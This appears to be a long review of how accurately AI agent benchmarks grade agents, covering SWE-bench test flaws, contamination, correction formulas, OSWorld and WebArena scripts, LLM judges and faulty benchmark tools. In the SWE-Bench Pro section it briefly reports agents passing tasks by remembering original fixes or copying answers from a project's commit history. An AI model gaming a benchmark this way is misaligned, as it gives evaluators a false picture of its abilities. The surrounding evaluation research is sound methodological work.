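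However, the objection can be overstated, because agents evidently tend to choose the same actions as people. Im and colleagues calculate that a single-route benchmark has up to a 66% chance of rejecting a valid action, which would be true if agents picked at random among the valid actions. At that rate, the benchmark would accept only about 1% of otherwise successful four-step tasks, and the measured score would have fallen almost to zero instead of by half.

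Im and colleagues also report 94.72% agreement with human evaluators, but to within rounding this figure reflects only how close two overall success rates are, 33.97% and 32.27%, so false passes and false fails can cancel out. On the tasks with the most crowded screens, matching any valid action gave a success rate of 47.91%, while people judged only 17.36% of live runs successful. There were just 16 such tasks, but the researchers explain the gap convincingly. After a valid but roundabout choice, the recording returns the agent to the short route that a person took, whereas a live agent has to finish the longer route itself.

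Some false fails come simply from flaws in the dataset. *AndroidControl-Curated* (2025) reports wrong reference actions and unclear instructions in AndroidControl, a widely used set of phone recordings. Running the app would prevent the false fails caused by wrong references, but not those caused by unclear instructions.

### Do recorded scores predict live success?

A score that is too low can still be useful if it ranks agents correctly. In *UI-S1*, Lu, Ye and colleagues (2025) compared models' scores on recorded phone sessions with their success on AndroidWorld. R², the share of the variation in one score explained by a curve fitted to the other, was 0.470 for AndroidControl and 0.398 for GUI Odyssey, another set of recordings. These relationships are weak for tests meant to stand in for live use.

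Lu and colleagues then changed the recorded test. It normally gives the model the person's earlier actions at each step, even if the model chose differently. The new version gives the model its own earlier actions and reasoning, and stops at the first action that doesn't match the recording. R² rose to 0.934 even though the grader still accepted only one route. This suggests that recorded scores rank models badly mainly for some reason other than correct actions being marked wrong. Ordinary recorded tests also don't measure how well a model continues from its own work.

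The 0.934 figure is probably too high. The paper's main results give average progress and AndroidWorld scores for 11 models and training variants, and a straight line fitted to all 11 has an R² of only about 0.60. For example, two models completed 17.1% and 17.8% of the recorded steps on average, but their AndroidWorld success rates were 16.4% and 31.5%.

A similar test in *Scaling, Benchmarking, and Reasoning of Vision-Language Agents for Mobile GUI Navigation* (Qu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) supports the general finding. The researchers kept the model's own action and reasoning in the history whenever the action matched the recording, and the resulting step score tracked AndroidWorld success better than the ordinary step score did. However, they compared only six models and fitted curves flexible enough to follow six points fairly closely. They present the method as an approximation, not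 a substitute for live testing.

*OpenCUA* (2025) tests desktop agents on 100 recorded tasks with several acceptable actions per step. Agents that scored higher on these tasks also tended to succeed more often in live runs limited to 15 steps. The researchers expected this for short runs, because an agent with few steps has little chance to repair its mistakes. The relationship may well be weaker when agents can take hundreds of steps.

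### When matching is the better choice

Matching an answer to a reference takes much less work and time than running it. Im and colleagues counted 17,458 lines of code for AndroidWorld's checks, or about 150 lines per task, and found live testing roughly five times slower than using recordings. Even for database queries, which are easy to run, Zhong and colleagues needed about a week on 16 processors to build their test databases. Running the reference queries on those databases took 75 minutes, compared with about one minute on the original databases.

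Matching an answer to a reference is safer than running it. Chen and colleagues had to build an isolated environment with a firewall because a generated program might damage the computer or send data elsewhere. In the SeeAct experiments, a person watched the agent on live websites to stop it from placing orders or changing accounts. Saved pages avoid these risks and are the same for every model.

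Matching can also isolate one skill. Lu and colleagues use ScreenSpot-V2, in which a model has to locate an item in a single screenshot. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, scored 18.3%, and Anthropic's computer-use model of the same year scored 83.0%. On whole AndroidWorld tasks, GPT-4o scored higher, with 34.5% to the Anthropic model's 27.9%. There, GPT-4o was given numbered marks on the screen, so it could choose a number instead of a position. The matching test revealed GPT-4o's weakness at locating items, which the marks had hidden, but it did not predict well which system would finish more tasks.

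Scores for individual steps can also explain a failure. Im and colleagues tested GUI-Owl, a small model trained for phone use, and found that it completed none of their tasks. When they left out the steps for opening the app and declaring the task finished, its success rate was 36.22%. A check on the final state would have recorded only the failures. *How GUI Agents Fail* (2026) similarly criticizes such checks because they can establish that an agent completed a task but not how reliably it carried out the steps.

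Matching is also enough for questions with one short answer, such as GAIA's. If the correct answer is a year, comparing the agent's answer to it shows whether the agent is right, without running anything.

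## Does passing the tests mean the software task was done?

Passing the tests is good evidence that a patch fixes the reported problem, but it isn't proof, and a correct patch can also fail. SWE-bench Verified is the most closely studied version of SWE-bench. One research team estimated that about 11% of the passing patches it studied from that benchmark were wrong, and another estimated about 20% for a later group of agents. OpenAI audited 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks and found serious flaws in about 82, most of which can make a correct patch fail. False passes and false fails partly cancel out in an average score, but they don't affect every agent equally.

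### How SWE-bench grades a patch

Each task comes from a problem that programmers have already solved. On GitHub, a website for developing and sharing software, somebody reports a fault or requests a feature in a post called an issue. A developer later proposes a solution in a pull request, which contains changes to the code and usually to the project's tests.

Jimenez and colleagues turned this history into a task by taking the project's files as they stood before the fix. The agent receives those files and the text of the issue, and submits a patch. It never sees the tests from the pull request. The grader applies the patch, adds those tests and runs two groups of them. Fail-to-pass tests fail on the original code, so passing them after the patch is evidence that the agent fixed the problem. Regression tests already pass on the original code, and if they still pass, that is evidence that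 the agent broke nothing else. The agent fails the task if any test in either group fails.

| Version | Tasks | How it differs |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | 2,294 | The original collection, from 12 Python projects |
| SWE-bench Lite | 300 | A smaller selection of more self-contained tasks |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | OpenAI had three engineers review each candidate task, and left out those with unclear descriptions or unfair tests |
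| SWE-Bench Pro | 731 public | Scale AI's harder successor, from 11 projects in several languages, with written requirements added to each issue |

The developers wrote their tests to confirm that one particular fix worked, not to judge every possible fix. The tests can therefore pass incorrect fixes and fail correct ones.

### Wrong patches that pass

Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, examined the passing patches of three agents on SWE-bench Verified. The grader ran only the test files that the developers had changed in their pull request. When Wang, Pradel and Liu ran every test file in each project, 7.8% of the passing patches failed at least one test, and the agents' scores fell by 4.5 percentage points on average. Benchmark maintainers could catch these errors by running the tests each project already has.

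Wang and colleagues then had a language model try to write tests that gave different results for an agent's patch and the developers' patch. It succeeded for 29.6% of the passing patches. Because a patch can behave differently and still be correct, they examined 77 of these patches by hand. They judged 22 certainly wrong and four correct, and could not decide about the other 51. From this they estimate that about 11% of all passing patches were wrong, which added roughly six points to the agents' scores. The true share could be considerably higher, because the estimate counts none of the undecided patches as wrong.

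One of the wrong patches was for SymPy, a Python library for algebra. With automatic evaluation switched off, creating an ordinary point on a plane produced an error message about imaginary coordinates. The agent's patch removed the error by skipping the check for imaginary coordinates whenever evaluation was off. The patch passed the tests, but it also let the library accept points that do have imaginary coordinates.

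Adding tests is a more direct way to find such patches. *UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to write extra tests, and two of the researchers reviewed each case in which an agent's patch and the developers' patch behaved differently. They found 36 tasks with too few tests. One involved a function that fits curves to data. The original test covered points with both values missing, and some patches that passed it crashed when only one value was missing.

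They also found errors in the script that reads the test results. The script sometimes treated a line of description as the name of a test, and correcting this changed the list of required tests for more than half of the tasks. Together, the new tests and the corrected script revealed 176 patches in Lite and 169 in Verified that had wrongly passed. The corrections changed 40.9% of the rankings in Lite (18 of 44) and 24.4% in Verified (11 of 45).

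Those percentages make the errors sound larger than they were. The leading agent on Verified fell only from 55.0% to 53.6%, and the second-place agent fell from 54.2% to 53.6%. When scores are this close, a few patches can change the ranking.

Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, found a much larger problem. They first wrote tests for parts of the changed code that the original tests had never run. Then they had a language model write plausible but wrong patches that passed the existing tests, and added tests to catch them. The 30 leading agents on Verified had produced 11,041 passing patches, of which the stronger tests rejected 2,184 (19.8%). Scores fell by 14.6 points on average, and the top agent fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which put it in fifth place.

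Tests written this way can be too strict because the developers' patch guides them. The researchers inspected all 500 tasks, found overly strict new tests in 53 and corrected them before calculating these results. When they excluded the new tests for those 53 tasks, the average drop was still 11.2 points.

Some of the remaining rejections are debatable. In one task from Django, a framework for building websites, an agent had to change how the software passes a password to a database program. The original test used a text password. The new one also uses other kinds of value, such as whole numbers, and 25 patches fail it because they don't convert the password to text. The issue, as the paper summarises it, doesn't mention such passwords. But the researchers examined 100 rejected patches and attributed 47 of the rejections to faulty logic and 35 to incomplete fixes, so most of the rejections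 probably reflect real mistakes.

### Would the project accept the patch?

A project may reject a patch even if it fixes the problem. In *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, reports an experiment with four maintainers from three of the projects in Verified. Maintainers decide which changes enter a project. METR gave the four 296 patches from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025, all but 31 of which had passed the tests. It mixed in 47 patches by human developers and did not tell the maintainers who had written each patch.

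The maintainers approved only 68% of the human patches, although the projects had accepted all of them. METR therefore divided each model's approval rate by 68%, so a model with an approval rate of 34% would get an adjusted score of 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would not have merged about half of the patches that passed the tests, and the models' scores were on average 24 points lower than their test scores.

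The maintainers rejected some of the passing patches because they didn't fix the problem or broke something else, and others for poor style or for ignoring the project's conventions. The agents had one attempt each and couldn't respond to comments, a step that patch-only submission leaves out. METR says that better instructions might solve many of these problems. The models are also old by late-2026 standards, and newer ones may do better.

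### Correct patches that fail

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reports an audit of the company's own benchmark. The audit covered the 138 tasks that o3, an earlier OpenAI model, had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and they found material flaws in about 82 of the tasks (59.4%). In about 49, the tests required details of how the developers had written their fix. In about 26, the tests covered behaviour that the task description left out. The remaining seven or so had other faults.

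Some tests for pylint, a tool for checking Python code, required an unnecessary detail. The issue said that the tool's diagrams should show the types that programmers had written into their code. The developers' fix happened to include a new function called `get_annotation`, and the tests load that function by name, although the issue never mentions the name. An agent that produced the right diagrams with a differently named function would therefore fail before the tests checked any diagrams.

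The other common flaw affected a SymPy task about `nthroot_mod`, a function that solves equations in modular arithmetic. The developers fixed three faults in one pull request. The task description covers only one of them, a missing solution of zero, but the tests cover all three. OpenAI's models often fixed the described fault but failed because of the other two.

The 59.4% figure doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose difficult tasks to audit, and flawed tests can make a task difficult. The 82 flawed tasks are 16.4% of Verified, which is closer to a minimum because the audit didn't cover the other 362 tasks.

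Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, looked for overly strict tests in every task. They gave two LLMs each task's description and tests, and flagged the task only if both judged that the tests would reject some reasonable fix. Among tasks whose status earlier reviews had established, this method flagged 89% of the overly strict ones and 4% of the sound ones. It flagged 117 tasks in Verified (23%) and 258 in Pro (35%). On average, the 30 leading agents solved 31% of the flagged Verified tasks and 88% of the others.

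Flagged tasks might simply be harder, so Aggarwal and Hu also had a language model loosen the tests it considered too strict, then regraded 2,186 patches that had failed only the fail-to-pass tests. The loosened tests accepted 61% of them. Looser tests accept more patches even if the original tests were fair, so the researchers made the model loosen tests for unflagged tasks too. Those loosened tests accepted 29% of the failed patches, mostly on five tasks. The difference is strong evidence that many of the flags were right.

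Not every accepted patch is correct, though. One loosened pylint test accepts any absolute path that names pylint, even a wrong one. Aggarwal and Hu therefore treat the gain of 33 to 60 tasks per agent, or up to 12 percentage points, as an upper bound.

METR found far fewer false fails. Its maintainers reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 tasks, and found a valid patch for only one task. With so small a sample, the true share could still be almost a fifth of tasks. The agents also differ. Leading agents solve most of the sound tasks, so flawed tasks cause a large part of their remaining failures, while weaker models fail more often because their patches are wrong.

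### Did the models already know the answers?

OpenAI's February audit also found contamination. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, which were worth 6.2 percentage points of its score. In one, the tests required an `edit_only` setting that the issue did not explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning mentioned that Django had added this setting around version 4.1. A model that has memorized Django's release notes can therefore pass a task that a model using only the issue would probably fail.

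OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three other models about every task in Verified, changing its approach over as many as 15 turns. GPT-5.2 reproduced the developers' fix from part of one issue's text. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from a changed file word for word. Gemini 3 Flash, given only a task's ID, supplied details of both the description and the fix. GPT-5 could see the answers while it asked the questions, so OpenAI used another model to check that GPT-5 had not revealed them.

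These examples show that all three models had seen some of the tasks in training. They don't show how much contamination raised any model's score, because OpenAI did not publish the share of tasks that each model remembered. OpenAI nevertheless concluded that recent gains on Verified increasingly reflected exposure to the benchmark. It stopped reporting Verified scores and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead.

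### How could a model score 80.3% on a partly broken benchmark?

OpenAI withdrew that recommendation less than five months later, on 8 July 2026, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*. It based the decision on an audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, in which an automatic filter first picked out 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents and a researcher, who made the final judgement, found 200 of Pro's 731 public tasks broken (27.4%). Software engineers, with five reviewing each task, found 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% are broken overall.

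Yet the best score on Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A score of 80.3% means passing 587 tasks, but the engineers counted only 482 sound ones. If their count is right, the best model passed at least 105 broken tasks.

This is partly because some faults make a task easier. Low-coverage tests check too little of the requested feature, so an incomplete patch can pass. The engineers named low coverage as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, or about 69 tasks. Even if the model passed all of those, it must also have passed at least 36 tasks with other faults.

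Those tasks are unfair but not always impossible. An agent may guess the name that a test requires, work it out from the project's conventions or remember the original fix, and some agents have copied answers from a project's commit history. Aggarwal and Hu found a 31% success rate on flagged Verified tasks, which is direct evidence that agents can pass overly strict tests. A "broken" task is therefore one whose grade is unreliable, even if some agents pass it.

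### Correcting a score for grading errors

If the error rates are known, a short formula gives the true success rate. Let p be the share of tasks the agent really solved. Let a be the share of wrong solutions that pass, and b the share of right solutions that fail. The observed score s consists of the right solutions that pass and the wrong ones that pass:

s = p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a

Rearranging gives:

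p = (s − a) / (1 − a − b)

For s = 0.60, a = 0.10 and b = 0.15, p is 0.50 / 0.75, or about 0.67. Out of 1,000 tasks, the agent solved about 667, and the tests wrongly rejected 100 of those solutions. It got the other 333 wrong, and the tests wrongly accepted 33 of those. That leaves 567 correct passes and 33 false ones, or 600 in all.

Other plausible error rates lead to very different results, even with the same observed score of 60%:

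| Wrong solutions that pass (a) | Right solutions that fail (b) | True success rate (p) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 15% | 71% |
| 10% | 15% | 67% |
| 10% | 0% | 56% |
| 20% | 5% | 53% |

In the formula, a is the share of *wrong* patches that pass, but studies of false passes mostly report the share of *passing* patches that are wrong, so it's easy to put in the wrong number. For the top agent in *SWE-ABS*, the original tests accepted 788 patches per 1,000 tasks and the stronger tests accepted 622. If the stronger tests were always right and there were no false fails, the agent got 378 tasks wrong and the original tests accepted 166 of those attempts, so a was about 44%. Using 20%, roughly the share of passing patches that were wrong, would give a true success rate of 73.5% instead of 62.2%.

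A different version of the formula avoids this conversion. Let f be the share of passes that are wrong, and g the share of fails that are right. Then:

p = s(1 − f) + (1 − s)g

The 30 agents in *SWE-ABS* averaged 73.6%, and the stronger tests lowered that by 14.6 points. In Aggarwal and Hu's experiment, the median gain from loosened tests was 45 tasks, or 9 points. Subtracting the 14.6 points and adding the 9 suggests a true success rate of about 68%. The estimate is rough because the two groups of 30 agents may not be the same and the 9 points are an upper bound. But it suggests that studying only one kind of error exaggerates how wrong the average score is.

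Both formulas assume that every patch is either right or wrong, which is doubtful when an issue is vague. They also assume that the error rates come from the same tasks and the same kind of agent as the score. But a strong agent's mistakes are likely to be more plausible than a weak agent's, and so harder for tests to catch. The effect of stronger tests varied even among the five leading agents in *SWE-ABS*, whose scores fell by 12.0 to 16.6 points.

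The first formula works only if a and b add up to less than 1. It also magnifies uncertainty. With the error rates in the worked example, three points of uncertainty in the observed score become four in the corrected score. Neither formula corrects for contamination, because a correct patch still counts as correct if the agent remembered it.

### In defence of tests

The best argument for tests is that the alternatives also have serious problems. The maintainers in METR's study rejected almost a third of the human patches that their own projects had once accepted. A set of tests applies the same standard to every agent, and researchers can rerun it cheaply whenever a new model appears. METR says its results are no reason to stop using benchmarks to compare models.

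Tests also measure large differences more reliably than small ones. Researchers graded every model on Pro with the same faulty tests, so those faults alone can't explain a rise from 23.3% to 80.3%, although memorised or copied answers may have contributed. The order of the leading agents on Verified is less certain. Yu and colleagues found that the old and new rankings had a correlation of 0.98 when the new ones used the tests from *UTBoost*, and 0.82 when they used those from *SWE-ABS*. A lead of one or two points on Verified is therefore weak evidence that one agent is better than another.

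### Repairs to the benchmarks

Adding tests catches more wrong patches but may reject correct ones, while loosening tests may accept wrong patches. Another option is to keep the tests unchanged and add to the task description any requirement that they check but it omits.

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) repaired Scale AI's benchmark mainly in this way. For example, a hidden test for a security scanner required an application to be listed as "Sample", but agents that followed the instructions listed it as "Sample.app". The new instructions tell the agent to remove the ".app" ending. No agent had solved the task before, but all five systems tested on the new version solved it. To check repairs like this, a second engineer who had not seen the original task or its solution wrote a patch from the new instructions alone. The repair went ahead only if that patch passed the hidden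 tests.

The project took 23 engineers 404 hours. The engineers and researchers repaired 391 of the 731 tasks and discarded 89, leaving 642. The 480 affected tasks are not comparable with OpenAI's 30%, because 223 of the repairs changed only files used in grading, for instance to stop the grader from running a project's entire test suite.

Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% of tasks on the repaired benchmark. This is good evidence that the tests now reject very few correct patches, but much weaker evidence that they reject wrong ones. The engineers discarded 33 tasks because of insufficient tests, but they wrote almost no new tests for the rest. When Yu and colleagues strengthened the tests for 150 of the original Pro tasks, scores fell by 16.5 points on average. Nobody has yet reported a similar experiment on the new version.

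Near-perfect scores also make it hard to compare the best systems. Dan and colleagues therefore selected 51 harder tasks. Scores on these ranged from 52.9% to 98.0%, but the tasks still do not reliably separate the top four systems.

Repairing a description without giving away the solution is difficult. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) describes an audit of SWE-Gym, a collection of similar tasks for training models. The auditors reported a test as too strict only if they could write an alternative patch that followed the description but failed the test. They then tried to add the missing requirements to the descriptions. Of 588 attempts, 184 passed both a check for leaked solutions and a second audit, and the auditors removed every task they could not repair. Adding requirements also makes a task less like an ordinary bug report, where a programmer often has to work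 out what the user would want.

Writing new tasks avoids some of these problems. The research group Epoch AI describes DeepSWE as a set of 113 tasks that the company Datacurve wrote from scratch. Its graders check what the software does instead of how the agent wrote it. Contamination is less likely because the solutions never entered the projects' public code. Datacurve also reviewed a sample of runs on Pro and found wrong verdicts in about a third, according to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*. Datacurve was promoting a rival benchmark, but OpenAI's audit gives its criticism some independent support.

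### What developers report in late 2026

SWE-Bench Pro has largely replaced Verified as the main public coding benchmark. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), says developers switched as scores on Verified approached their limit. Pro remained in use after OpenAI's withdrawal. In October 2026, Dan and colleagues wrote that its scores were still widely reported in model releases, and they published the repaired version partly for that reason.

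Some developers add warnings to their scores. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, notes that in April 2026 OpenAI added a comment about evidence of memorisation to its Pro score for GPT-5.5. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7, it reported results on Verified, Pro and a multilingual version, and said that its checks had flagged possible memorisation in some tasks.

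Developers also report scores on private benchmarks, which outsiders can't check. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 scored 73.1% on one called Expert-SWE, but didn't describe the tasks or test other companies' models. In May 2026 the coding-tool company Cursor led an announcement with results from its own CursorBench. Ganhotra proposes that every published score, including those from private benchmarks, should come with the results of any audits, the requirements hidden in the tests, the checks for leaked answers and a second score on any cleaner subset of the tasks.

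## How accurate are checks on the final state of a website or computer?

Scripts that check the final state can both reject finished work and accept unfinished work, but on websites they wrongly reject more often. *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) had experts review runs by web agents and found that the benchmarks' scripts had failed 44% of the successful runs, and that 16% of the runs they passed were unsuccessful. Accuracy depends largely on the evidence a script examines. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) audited runs that had been scored as failures. It found no mistakes in 24 runs scored by scripts that look up database records, but WebArena's scripts, which often rely on typed answers, had wrongly failed 5 of 23 runs.

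### From setup to score in OSWorld

Suppose an OSWorld task requires the agent to complete a table in a spreadsheet. A configuration file specifies everything about the task except the agent's actions. The benchmark's software first restores a virtual machine from a snapshot, downloads the spreadsheet into it and opens the file in LibreOffice Calc. The agent then works from screenshots, a text description of the screen, or both. It stops when it declares the task finished or impossible, or when it runs out of steps.

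Xie and colleagues divide the grading into three stages. First, post-processing makes the evidence easy to collect, for instance by bringing a spreadsheet's window to the front and saving the file. A "getter" function then copies the file out of the virtual machine, and another may download a correct version for comparison. Finally, an evaluator function compares the two files, or checks particular properties such as the page style, and returns a score from 0 to 1.

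Each stage affects what a pass means. If post-processing saves the file, an agent can pass without having saved its work. If the getter fetches only the spreadsheet, the evaluator can't detect that the agent deleted another file. If the evaluator compares the spreadsheet with a single correct version, it has the same weakness as reference matching, even though it examines a real file.

Other tasks need different evidence. To find out whether an agent has deleted Amazon's cookies, the getter fetches the browser's cookie data and the evaluator checks that none of the cookies are Amazon's, which requires no reference file. If the task is to compose an email, the script reads the open message through the accessibility tree, a structured description of the screen that operating systems provide for tools such as screen readers. Xie and colleagues spent about two hours per task writing and examining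 these checks, and over 400 hours on further rounds of corrections.

### Answers, addresses and database records

WebArena's scripts check the agent's typed answer, the address of the page it finished on, and the content of pages on the site. An address shows that the agent reached a page but not that it did anything there. Page content is better evidence for a task such as posting a comment, because the script can check whether the comment appears.

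Typed answers cause the most obvious mistakes. In an example from Lù and colleagues, a user asks for the closest national park to the largest city in Maine. The agent correctly names Acadia National Park in a full sentence, but the script wrongly fails it because the answer has to be exactly "Acadia National Park". The script never looks at the website, so this isn't an error in checking the website's state.

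WorkArena's scripts look up particular records and fields in ServiceNow's database, so how the agent words its report makes no difference. For example, if the user wants a request assigned to a colleague, a script can read the name in the relevant field.

### An audit of 150 failed runs

Dong and colleagues examined 150 published runs that five benchmarks had scored as failures. They sampled at random within each benchmark and spread the sample across agents. They took 57 runs from OSWorld and the other 93 from the collection Lù and colleagues assembled, so the two studies are not independent.

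Two language models, GPT-5.5 and a version of Claude Sonnet, read the reasoning, actions and screenshots from every run. They labelled each fail as correct, a false fail, the result of a broken task, or unclear. Two groups of people then separately labelled 104 of the runs without seeing the models' labels. These were all 74 runs on which the models disagreed about the verdict or the cause of failure, and 30 on which they agreed. For these 104 runs, the human labels took priority, and a majority vote settled disagreements.

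| Benchmark | Failed runs | False fails | Broken tasks | Unclear | Share of fails that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 57 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 17.5% |
| WebArena | 23 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 21.7% |
| VisualWebArena | 23 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 13.0% |
| WorkArena | 24 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0% |
| AssistantBench | 23 | 0 | 5 | 2 | 21.7% |
| All | 150 | 16 | 7 | 5 | 15.3% |

In total, 10.7% of the fails were false fails and 4.7% came from broken tasks. A fail on a broken task is accurate because the agent didn't do the task, but it isn't evidence about the agent because no agent could have done it. For example, one OSWorld task required the battery percentage of a virtual machine that had no battery information.

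WebArena and AssistantBench have the same error rate for different reasons. WebArena's scripts rejected acceptable answers, which a more tolerant grader would have accepted. AssistantBench's questions require agents to research on the live web, and all five of its errors came from broken tasks, which a more tolerant grader would not have fixed. In one, the search engine returned an error and the agent then encountered a CAPTCHA, a test that websites use to keep out automated visitors.

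The samples are too small for precise comparisons. With 5 errors in 23 runs, WebArena's true error rate could plausibly be from about 10% to 42%. WorkArena's checks made no errors in the sample, but their true error rate could still be as high as about 14%. Looking up records may also be less reliable on other tasks. On WorkArena++, a harder set of ServiceNow tasks, experts working with Lù and colleagues judged that GPT-4o succeeded in 18.4% of runs, but the scripts passed only 4.6%.

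The labels are uncertain. On the 104 runs that everyone reviewed, one model marked 7.7% of the fails as wrong and one human group marked 20.2%. Dong and colleagues deliberately included the hardest cases in that set, so agreement on ordinary runs is probably better. Without screenshots, one model found 8 false fails instead of 14, and the other found 6 instead of 10. Such errors are much harder to detect when researchers publish only a text record of their agents' actions.

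### What share of successes do the scripts reject?

The 10.7% figure is the share of runs marked as failures that had actually succeeded. The share of successful runs that the scripts marked as failures can be much higher. The audit covered no passing runs, so it can't be used to calculate that second share or to detect false passes.

Lù and colleagues collected 1,302 runs by agents built on four models, on WebArena, VisualWebArena, AssistantBench, WorkArena and WorkArena++. Six experts judged whether each run had succeeded. When a second expert judged one agent's WebArena runs, the two agreed on 89.3% of them.

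The researchers compared the scripts with the experts using two measures. Precision is the share of passes that were right, and it was 83.8%. Recall is the share of real successes that passed, and it was only 55.9%. To see how these rates relate to the audit's, suppose that agents really succeeded in 300 of 1,000 runs:

| | Script passes the run | Script fails the run | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent succeeded | 168 | 132 | 300 |
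| Agent did not succeed | 32 | 668 | 700 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

The scripts marked 132 of the 300 successful runs (44%) as failures. Those 132 runs are only 16.5% of the 800 marked as failures, because most of the 800 had in fact failed. The measured success rate is 20%, and the true rate is 30%.

The same calculation with real data gives a result close to the audit's. Averaged over the four agents, experts judged about 38% of the WebArena runs successful. The scripts passed 26%, and 79% of those passes were right. The successes they missed therefore made up almost 18% of all runs, or about 24% of the runs they marked as failures. The audit by Dong and colleagues found 21.7%. The similar figures are reassuring about the labelling but are not independent confirmation, because the audit drew on the same collection.

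The share of fail verdicts that are wrong also rises as agents improve. Suppose a stronger agent really succeeds in 800 of 1,000 runs and the scripts make errors at the same rates as before. They would wrongly fail 353 successful runs and correctly fail 191 unsuccessful ones, so about 65% of the fail verdicts would be wrong. An audit of weak agents' failures may therefore greatly understate this share for strong agents. Either kind of rate can be used in the matching version of the correction formula for software tests, as long as it comes from similar agents.

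On WebArena, the scripts lowered some agents' scores much more than others, which changed the ranking:

| Agent's model | Experts | Scripts | GPT-4o as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55.1% | 30.8% | 64.1% |
| GPT-4o | 42.3% | 25.6% | 50.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 33.3% | 29.5% | 52.6% |
| Llama 3.3 | 22.4% | 18.4% | 27.6% |

GPT-4o scored nine points higher than Qwen2.5-VL when experts judged the results, but four points lower when scripts did. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 24 points lower with the scripts than with the experts, while Qwen2.5-VL scored only four points lower. One possible reason is that some models answer in full sentences and others in a word or two. A script that requires an exact match could reject a full sentence that a user would accept.

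### Language models as judges

Lù and colleagues also tested 12 LLM judges, which read a record of each run and decided whether the agent had succeeded. The judges made the opposite mistake and passed runs that had failed. The most precise judge overall used GPT-4o. It recognised 83.1% of the real successes, far more than the scripts did, but about 30% of the runs it passed had failed. It also ranked the Qwen2.5-VL agent above the GPT-4o agent on WebArena, so using this judge instead of scripts would not have corrected that error.

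The judges often accepted what the agents wrote as true. In one VisualWebArena task, the agent had to buy the cheapest cereal with a cartoon character on the box. It put the right cereal in the cart and stopped, and the judge counted this as a purchase. In another, the agent opened the second item in the first row of a page after writing that it was the second item in the second row, and the judge repeated the mistake. A script that looked for an order, or checked which product page was open, would have caught these errors.

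These judges used models from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones are much better. In *OSWorld-Pro*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) broke 305 desktop tasks into 2,814 subgoals and had people label every step of an agent's run. At its highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol was right about whether the agent had completed a subgoal 94.1% of the time, compared with 95.6% for a second person. It was much worse at recognising impossible subgoals, scoring 61.9 compared with 91.6 for people on a measure where 100 is perfect agreement with the human labels. A modern judge may therefore be nearly as good as a person at assessing finished work but still judge broken tasks poorly.

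### When the environment reports changes it did not make

State checks also assume that the environment works as its designers describe. In *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?*, Bellibatlu, Wang and Zhang (2026) tested this assumption for 34 tools that agents use to change data in four benchmarks. For most of the tools, they turned the description into a "contract" of precise conditions, then had a program call the tool and compare the stored data before and after. They confirmed faults in seven tools and a related problem in one grader. They found most of these by reading the code before confirming them with the program.

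The most serious case is MedAgentBench, in which agents look up and update patient information in a simulated health-record system. When an agent sends an update, the software checks that the data are in a valid format and replies that the request was "accepted and executed successfully", but it doesn't change any record. The MedAgentBench paper discloses this simplification, but the agent's instructions don't mention it.

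MedAgentBench has 150 tasks that involve an update. Its grader looks in the transcript for the reply to the agent's request and checks the request's contents. It decides 60 of the tasks from the transcript alone. For the other 90 it also consults stored data, but it never checks whether that data contains the update. Published success rates on these tasks range from 0% to 71.33% for 12 models, and they measure whether the agent composed the right request.

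That is still useful evidence, since composing the request is probably the hard part. But the design could penalise careful agents. An agent that rereads the record after updating it would find the old values, and might reasonably conclude that the update failed and send it again.

A grader that inspects stored data can have a similar problem. τ²-bench tests customer-service agents, and one of its tools adds mobile data to a customer's phone line. According to its description, the tool requires an active line, but the code that should check this is disabled, so the tool also adds data to suspended lines and bills the customer. Bellibatlu and colleagues modified the 1,120 tasks whose reference solutions use this tool, adding steps that suspended the line beforehand and restored it afterwards. The grader gave every run full marks with the faulty tool and failed every run after they repaired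 the tool.

They designed these runs to expose the fault, and none of the reference solutions trigger it, so the experiment doesn't show that any published score is wrong. It does show that the grader can't detect the fault when an agent triggers it. In the same benchmark's airline tasks, the tool for cancelling a reservation never releases the seats. The grader compares the agent's final database with the reference solution's, but both runs use the faulty tool, so the comparison can't show that the seats are still taken.

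Bellibatlu and colleagues checked every tool that changes data in AgentDojo, a benchmark for testing agents' security. At least 5 of the 25 did not do what their descriptions said. One tool's description says a cancelled event will no longer appear in the calendar, but the event still appears. The real number may be higher, because their checking program missed most of the faults they planted to test it.

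### How XLANG Lab repaired OSWorld

Users reported about 300 more problems with OSWorld after its release, despite hundreds of hours of checking beforehand. According to XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025), about ten people from the group behind the benchmark spent roughly two months fixing them. They mostly changed the graders rather than the tasks, to keep new scores as comparable as possible with old ones.

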